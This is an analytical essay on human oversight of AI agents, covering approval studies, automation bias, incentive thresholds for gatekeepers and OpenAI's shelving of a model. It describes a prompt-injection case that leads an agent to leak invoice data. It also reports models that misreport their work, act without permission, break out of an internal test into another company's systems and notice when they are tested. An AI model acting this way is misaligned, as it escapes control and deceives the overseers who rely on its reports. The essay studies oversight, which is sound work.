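The tasks and participants differed, but the rarity of bad requests probably explains part of the gap, since someone who has just refused two requests has a reason to read the next one closely. If so, human approval works worst with an agent that is nearly always right. Passi and Singh likewise warn that reliable agents can be harder to oversee.

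People also refuse actions they should allow. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants using the best screen refused 14% of the harmless requests. If an agent proposed 10,000 actions and 1% were unsafe, reviewers with the same rates would stop 76 of the 100 unsafe actions and block about 1,400 legitimate ones. Real reviewers who saw so few unsafe actions would probably approve more actions of both kinds.

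Setting rules in advance did not stop people from approving actions they had not requested. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which sent most decisions back to them. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants had personally approved 133.

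Some of those approvals may have been sensible. For example, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but would do little harm. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Participants reported feeling in control under every design, so a gatekeeper shouldn't accept an approver's confidence as evidence of actual control.

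### What the approver can see

An approver may read a request carefully and still have no way to know that it is wrong. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who sees only the last step.

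Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, with 20 people using each.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

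Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the further gain from reorganizing them could be due to chance.

Poor prompts matter outside the laboratory too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

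A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped participants find an agent's errors faster and raised their confidence, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but their checks could not expose the hidden defects. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

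A clerk could mistakenly approve a refund after checking the name, order number and amount, without seeing that the customer had already claimed three refunds that week. The screen would have to show the earlier claims, because even a more careful clerk couldn't see them otherwise.

### Doctors and automated advice

Researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, long before AI agents existed. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share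 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Newer studies with different tasks found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 assessments with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong advice in 38 cases, about 7%, and corrected a mistake because of good advice in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

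Some results clearly favor combining people with AI. In a randomized trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI advice made pathologists less accurate in only 0.6% of observations and more accurate in a larger share. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another 2026 trial, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

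These trials measure whether advice helps doctors on average, but a gatekeeper who requires human approval needs to know whether people catch the AI's mistakes. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and its errors reduce doctors' accuracy in those cases by 60 points, the errors lower overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. Good advice in the other 98% could easily make up for that, but the doctors would still provide little protection when the AI was wrong.

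### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that this safeguard didn't work, because most research showed that people could not do this reliably. They followed bad advice, and when they overrode an algorithm they often made the decision worse. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

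Green thought the task was part of the problem. An agency often adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to identify the algorithm's wrong predictions, which can be harder than making the predictions on their own.

His second objection was that oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt and shift the blame when those systems fail. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective was responsible for a poor investigation, but the chief and the vendors had put the system into use. Passi and Singh apply this concern to agents, whose users may become "moral crumple zones" that absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A company's sign-off rule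 can have the same effect if it gives a senior engineer responsibility for AI-assisted changes but no time to examine them.

Green also criticized a Wisconsin court that let judges consider a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the need to check its quality. The OPM memo on federal hiring raises a similar problem by treating an official's independent review as the real basis for a decision.

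There are good replies to parts of this argument. Green cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He also acknowledges that people can do better if they record their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's. The results from Hossain and colleagues also suggest that design matters. Some agent errors are also easier to check than a prediction about whether a defendant will commit another crime. For example, a clerk can compare a refund with the price on the receipt.

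*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and argues that institutions should be designed to address this. Green also proposes an institutional solution rather than letting algorithms run unsupervised. He wants agencies to justify each use in writing, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before they start.

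The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Awareness may not be enough. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

### What experienced users do instead

Many experienced users of coding agents stop approving each action but continue to watch the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to interrupting about 9%.

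Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve actions one at a time and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. A user who interrupts a bad plan may prevent more harm than one who approves 40 commands without reading them. The auto mode data fit this view. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to have more opinions about an overall approach than about a single command.

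A survey by outside researchers found a similar mix of habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents, and 52.3% checked the work afterward. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

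More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context or corrections, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more help. The figures come from one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test before release. By contrast, a clerk who issues a refund to test it can't recover the money if the customer is a fraudster.

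Anthropic advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, and suggests asking instead whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in. It has a commercial interest in this advice, because agents are worth more when they don't wait for people. The experiments still support its advice against approving every action. They provide less evidence that monitoring works better, because none of them measured how often a person watching an agent stops a harmful action in time.

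### How many reviewers approval takes

A deployer can estimate the staff needed for human approval by multiplying the number of actions per day by the minutes per review, then dividing by the minutes one person can spend reviewing each day. The table uses 10,000 actions a day and six hours of daily review per person.

| Time per review | Basis | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Average in Yan's group that approved every action | 4 |
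| 33 seconds | Median in Hossain and colleagues' study when the screen stated the consequence | 15 |
| 4 minutes | Assumed time for a clerk to check a refund | 111 |
| 15 minutes | Assumed time for a bank investigator to reopen a fraud alert | 417 |

An organization that plans for four reviewers is therefore assuming that they will decide very quickly. At $25 an hour for an eight-hour day, 111 reviewers would cost about $22,000 a day, or $2.22 per action. If they caught 60% of the agent's mistakes and each mistake cost $100, the reviews would save money only if the agent got more than 3.7% of its actions wrong. A deployer should probably not give autonomy to an agent that unreliable anyway.

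If a threshold limited approval to 5% of actions, six people could spend four minutes on each. This is sensible if most of the possible harm lies in that 5%, as it may with large refunds. It is much less useful when a small action, such as a one-line command that deletes a database, can do great damage.

### The Agriculture Department's alternative

On October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, publicly called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" for lack of staff, saying "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and report back.

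Under Rojas's conditions, agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. The agency should have a good risk management framework, analyze its networks, continuously monitor the networks and tools, and maintain a "demilitarized zone," a buffer between its internal systems and outside networks. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping people in the loop and said that whoever gives a gun to a child remains responsible for the consequences.

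The staffing calculation supports Rojas if "in the loop" means that someone carefully approves every action. His conditions would also limit the damage from a hacked agent more dependably than a tired reviewer. But they mainly address security. An agent with minimal privileges on a well-protected network could still wrongly reject a farmer's loan application, and network monitoring wouldn't reveal the mistake. If that use were high-impact, the agency would still have to provide suitable human oversight.

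### Testing the approver

An organization can measure how well human approval works by testing it with deliberate errors. Over a month, the retailer could add 100 wrong recommendations to the clerk's queue and set the payment system to block them whatever the clerk decides. If the clerk caught 60, the clerk's true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The finance director could then raise the upper bound on the agent's error rate from the 250-refund pilot, which turned up no errors, from 1.2% to 2% to allow for errors the clerk missed.

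The test would also show which mistakes the clerk misses. If most of the missed mistakes involved repeat claims, the retailer could add the customer's refund history to the screen and run the test again. If the clerk still missed most of them, the retailer would do better to have the payment system hold any refund to a customer with three recent claims. Planted mistakes might also keep the clerk alert, because the clerk would see wrong recommendations more often.

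## Why gatekeepers and developers judge the same system differently

The retailer's finance director and the refund agent's vendor may disagree about letting the agent pay refunds alone, even though a clerk who catches most planted mistakes makes it safer. They could agree, from the same pilot results, on how likely the agent is to be safe and still want different decisions, because they would gain and lose different amounts.

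### The approval threshold

Suppose the agent is either safe or unsafe, and *p* is the probability that it is safe, given the evidence. Approving a safe agent brings a benefit *B*, approving an unsafe one does harm *L*, and refusing changes nothing. On average, approval is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when *p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*).

If *B* is $10,000 and *L* is $40,000, the threshold is 40/50, or 0.80. These amounts include the gains and losses of everyone involved, including the customers, but the person who decides usually gets only a share of each.

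| Whose gains and losses count | Gain if safe | Loss if unsafe | Approves when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
| A gatekeeper with 10% of the benefit and 50% of the blame | 1 | 20 | 0.95 |
| A developer with 50% of the benefit and 10% of the harm | 5 | 4 | 0.44 |

A gatekeeper and a developer can both read the evidence correctly and still disagree about approval, because they gain or lose different amounts from it. If everyone is 90% sure after the pilot that the agent is safe, approval is worth 5 overall and 4.1 to the developer, but the gatekeeper loses 1.1 and so would refuse an agent that is worth approving. If everyone is only 60% sure, approval does an average of 10 in net harm, yet the developer still gains 1.4.

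A person's threshold depends on the ratio of their share of the harm to their share of the benefit. Anyone with equal shares, whether 1% of each or 60%, has a threshold of 0.80. Making people bear more of the harm therefore improves their decisions only if their share of it is currently smaller than their share of the benefit.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes no loss for refusing a safe agent. If the gatekeeper in the table also lost 4 for each safe agent refused, the threshold would fall from 0.95 to 20/(1 + 4 + 20), or 0.80. Few gatekeepers face such a loss, because wrongful refusals seldom leave a record.

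The formula also uses the same *p* for both sides. In practice, a vendor usually knows more about its agent than the buyer does, and it may not disclose an error rate that could lose it the sale. It may also be too optimistic.

In practice, there are more options than approving or rejecting a system. If a lower payment cap reduced the possible harm from 40 to 10 and the benefit only from 10 to 8, the threshold for everyone would fall from 0.80 to 0.56. The finance director could also ask for more tests.

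The gatekeeper and the developer in the table together receive 60% of the benefit and bear 60% of the harm. The other 40% of each goes to people who aren't consulted, such as the retailer's customers.

### Liability and reputation

Two older theories explain why gatekeepers share the blame. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people for misconduct they neither committed nor mainly profited from, but might have prevented. Kraakman's gatekeeper liability falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts can keep a company from selling shares.

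Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability made sense only under four conditions. Direct penalties must be too weak to deter the wrongdoer, and gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to refuse. Gatekeepers must also be able to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, and the wrongdoer must be unable to find a more lenient one. The last condition is hard to meet in private certification of AI agents, because the vendor normally picks its assessor.

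An assessor can also have the same incentives as the developer. If its fees amount to 5% of the benefit and it bears 1% of the harm, its threshold is 0.44. Making it liable for 5% of the harm would raise the threshold to 0.80. Imposing the same liability on the gatekeeper in the table, whose threshold is already 0.95, would only cause more wrongful refusals.

Government regulators seldom pay damages, but they have reputations to protect. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that an agency's power depends on what Congress, companies, doctors, patients and other audiences believe about it. In the early 1960s, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. Her refusal helped establish the FDA as a protector of patients, and Congress strengthened its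 powers in 1962. Approving a drug that later injures people damages this reputation, and withdrawing the drug doesn't fully restore it.

Reputation can also push a regulator toward approval. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists protested the FDA's delays, and the agency gave patients earlier access to experimental drugs. Those patients knew what they were waiting for and had organized. Shoppers whose refunds are slow because a retailer rejected an AI agent are unlikely to organize, so its finance director will hear mostly from customers whom an approved agent has harmed.

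### Tests that discourage weak applicants

A vendor that knows its agent is bad may still apply for approval in case it passes by luck. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, worked out how strict a test must be to discourage this. The regulator announces the test first. The applicant, who knows the quality of its product, then decides whether to pay *c* for a trial. Approval earns the applicant *b* even if the product is bad. If a bad product passes with probability *A*, applying earns *Ab* − *c* on average, which is a loss when *A* is below *c*/*b*. If a trial costs $30,000 and approval is worth $600,000, a bad product's chance of passing must be below 5%.

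The need to deter bad products gives regulators a reason for strict tests, which are otherwise hard to justify. Under one common criterion examined in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), a test at the 5% significance level makes sense only if the regulator weighs losses from bad approvals about 102 times as heavily as losses from rejecting good products. A regulator that weighed them three times as heavily would use a 34% level. But a lax test also attracts more bad products, whose supply may be almost unlimited. Tetenov puts the level needed to deter them at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before a drug's approval.

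Trials of software cost much less. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has about an 8% chance of completing a 250-refund pilot without a mistake. If the contract is worth $50,000, that chance is worth about $4,000 to the vendor, which has nothing to lose if the retailer pays for the pilot. The retailer could charge the vendor for the clerk's time, or it could require 500 refunds without a mistake, which would reduce the value of the vendor's chance to about $330. It should also limit how many times the vendor can repeat the pilot.

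None of this deters a vendor that sincerely believes its bad agent is good.

### Who decides when testing stops

An applicant can gain an advantage without hiding anything. Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019) studies this in a model where an applicant gathers evidence gradually and chooses when to stop. The applicant and the regulator hold the same beliefs about the product, as Tetenov notes of an earlier version.

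Suppose a safe agent gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, an unsafe one gets one in 50 wrong, and both sides start by thinking each equally likely. Every correct refund multiplies the odds of safety by 0.999/0.98, or about 1.02. After 73 correct refunds in a row, the probability that the agent is safe passes 0.80. A single mistake divides the odds by 20, which cancels about 156 correct refunds. A vendor that needs only 0.80 should stop at the 73rd refund and apply, because more correct refunds wouldn't help it and a mistake could push the probability back below 0.80.

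A finance director who weighs everyone's interests would then approve agents worth an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, so the pilot does no good on average. The director would do better to announce a requirement of 0.90 before the pilot and stick to it when the vendor comes back with 73 clean refunds. Meeting that requirement takes about 115 clean refunds and makes each approval worth 5 on average. If the requirement is much too high, vendors with good agents may not bother to start.

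### One standard for every disease

Regulators can also be too cautious in some cases and too lax in others. The FDA's usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones, using data on how much each disease shortens and worsens lives. They estimated that the best chance to allow was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and about 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. By their estimates, the usual standard was too cautious for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. They found the same pattern in a later, revised analysis with Leah Isakov.

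These estimates depend on how the researchers valued a year of life and the side effects of treatment. But the same reasoning applies to agents, where a gatekeeper might otherwise set one error limit for everything. A city with no Somali-speaking staff gains a lot from even a mediocre translation agent. If the benefit were 40 instead of 10 and the harm stayed at 40, the threshold would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

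### When the gatekeeper is the less cautious side

Some gatekeepers are cautious, as the table suggests. Most members of Utah's medical board, who stood to gain little from Doctronic's success, asked the state to suspend the program.

Other gatekeepers have more to gain from approving a system. The head of a federal flood program may accept an agent's risks partly to clear a backlog, and OPM told officials in its memo on hiring they had been too cautious. Halting Doctronic's AI would be a setback for the Utah office that decides whether it may advance. A developer can also be stricter than its customer, as Anthropic was when it insisted on tighter limits than the military wanted, though that dispute was also about who should decide.

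Companies can create the same incentives. If a chief executive pays a risk officer a bonus for each agent in service, the officer might in effect receive 60% of the benefit and bear 10% of the harm. The officer's threshold would be 4/(6 + 4), or 0.40, which is below the developer's.

The formula fits all of these cases, but that is partly because nobody has measured the shares. A better test would give developers, risk officers and regulators the same evidence, then ask each for a decision and a probability that the system is safe. If the groups gave similar probabilities but made different decisions, the likely reason would be their incentives or values. If their probabilities differed, they would mostly be disagreeing about the evidence.

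### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

When a developer decides whether to release its own model, the same company is both developer and gatekeeper. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI added in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that this came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. An OpenAI executive responded that automation had helped the company strike a good balance.

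On September 28, 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The two faults are worse together because deployers often rely on an agent's own report to learn that it has exceeded its task.

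The model was also better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar." According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), Jain explained that the model had become more persistent and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. A model that keeps looking for ways around obstacles finishes more tasks, but it may also break rules that stand in its way.

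OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model. Its annual developer conference was the next day. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and expects rivals to try to take advantage.

OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Jackson adds that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The company also had other new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

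Those recent launches matter because the benefit of releasing a new model is only what it adds to the old one. If GPT-6.1 Astra added 2 instead of 10, with the possible harm still at 40, the threshold for everyone would rise from 0.80 to 0.95, and the developer's own threshold would rise from 0.44 to 0.80. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to hold back a modest upgrade and still release a major new model that is just as likely to be unsafe.

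OpenAI's earlier actions are evidence against dismissing the cancellation as publicity, because they were expensive. In the summer, its models had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, a hold on the largest planned training run, and "great cost and delays" to research. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Outsiders can't check most of this, but a company that only wanted attention could have gotten it by spending less.

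It is harder to tell how strict the standard was. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which was itself worrying. According to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports OpenAI's findings that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI may have found it much milder. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

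A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can also lower its standards without noticing. If it allowed each release to be 5% worse than the one before, the tenth could be 63% worse than the starting point. A fixed limit on unauthorized actions would prevent this.

A release decision also comes too late for some dangers, since the model that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any advanced model continues a major form of training. OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases.

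### Making developers bear more of the harm

Liability would move the developer's threshold in the right direction. In the example, a developer that receives half the benefit should bear half the harm, which gives a threshold of 0.80. If it had to pay for all the harm, its threshold would rise to 0.89 and it would hold back some systems worth releasing.

The law often falls short of this. A start-up with $5 million can't pay for $40 million of harm, so it bears only an eighth of it, however strict the law is. Required insurance would help if the insurer had enough money and charged riskier developers more. Liability also works only if someone notices the harm and sues. A customer who is wrongly denied a $60 refund probably won't do either, so the retailer could require the vendor to pay a fixed sum for each wrongful refusal found in a monthly sample.

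Gatekeepers may face even less liability. The legal scholars Eckstein and Shapira find that outside firms hired to check companies' compliance are rarely held accountable for failures, even though people expect a lot of them.

### Testing by outsiders

Better evidence can settle a disagreement without changing anyone's incentives. The developer and gatekeeper in the table disagree only when the probability of safety is between 0.44 and 0.95. If independent tests raise it to 0.99, both will approve, and if they lower it to 0.20, both will refuse.

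Test results have to be reported honestly, which depends partly on who pays the testers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

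Buyers of AI agents could copy most of this approach by having vendors pay into a fund that assigns a tester to each product, and by having a second tester repeat a tenth of the work. But an agent's behavior is harder to measure than chimney smoke, and a second tester won't catch an agent that recognizes both tests and behaves differently during them.

### Permission in stages

A small first stage doesn't by itself lower the threshold, because it usually reduces the benefit and the harm by the same proportion. It helps because the gatekeeper learns something and can still stop. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of being safe, so that full approval would do an average of 10 in net harm. A pilot at 5% of full scale would do an average of 0.5 in net harm. If the pilot passed every safe agent and caught 90% of the unsafe ones, fully approving those that passed would produce an average of 6 in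 benefit and 1.6 in harm, for a net benefit of 4.4. After subtracting the pilot's harm, the whole plan would have a net benefit of 3.9.

If the pilot caught only half of the unsafe agents, the plan would lose 2.5 on average. The pilot has to catch about two-thirds of them to break even. A staged rollout therefore works well for wrong refunds, which a clerk can find within a week, and badly for failures that appear only at full scale. The gatekeeper also has to be willing to stop the rollout after the retailer has reassigned its clerks and announced the new service.

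### Separating the approver from the beneficiary

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, and wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release, and for government action that changes developers' incentives. The company also says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Under shared standards, a company that holds back a model would lose fewer customers because its rivals would have to meet the same requirements.

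A government agency doesn't automatically have the right incentives either. If it wants to use the model for its own work, or wants its country's developers to stay ahead, it may be less cautious than the company.

An approver who shares any of the blame but none of the benefit has a threshold of 1, and so should refuse anything that isn't certain to be safe. An approver who shares neither has no reason under the formula to read the evidence carefully.

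An independent approver should therefore be accountable for refusing good systems as well as for approving bad ones. For three months, the retailer could let some of the agents it refuses keep making recommendations that nobody acts on, and compare them with the clerks' decisions. If most of those agents did better than the clerks, the finance director's standard was probably too strict. The director's annual review could cover these results as well as the losses from agents the director approved.
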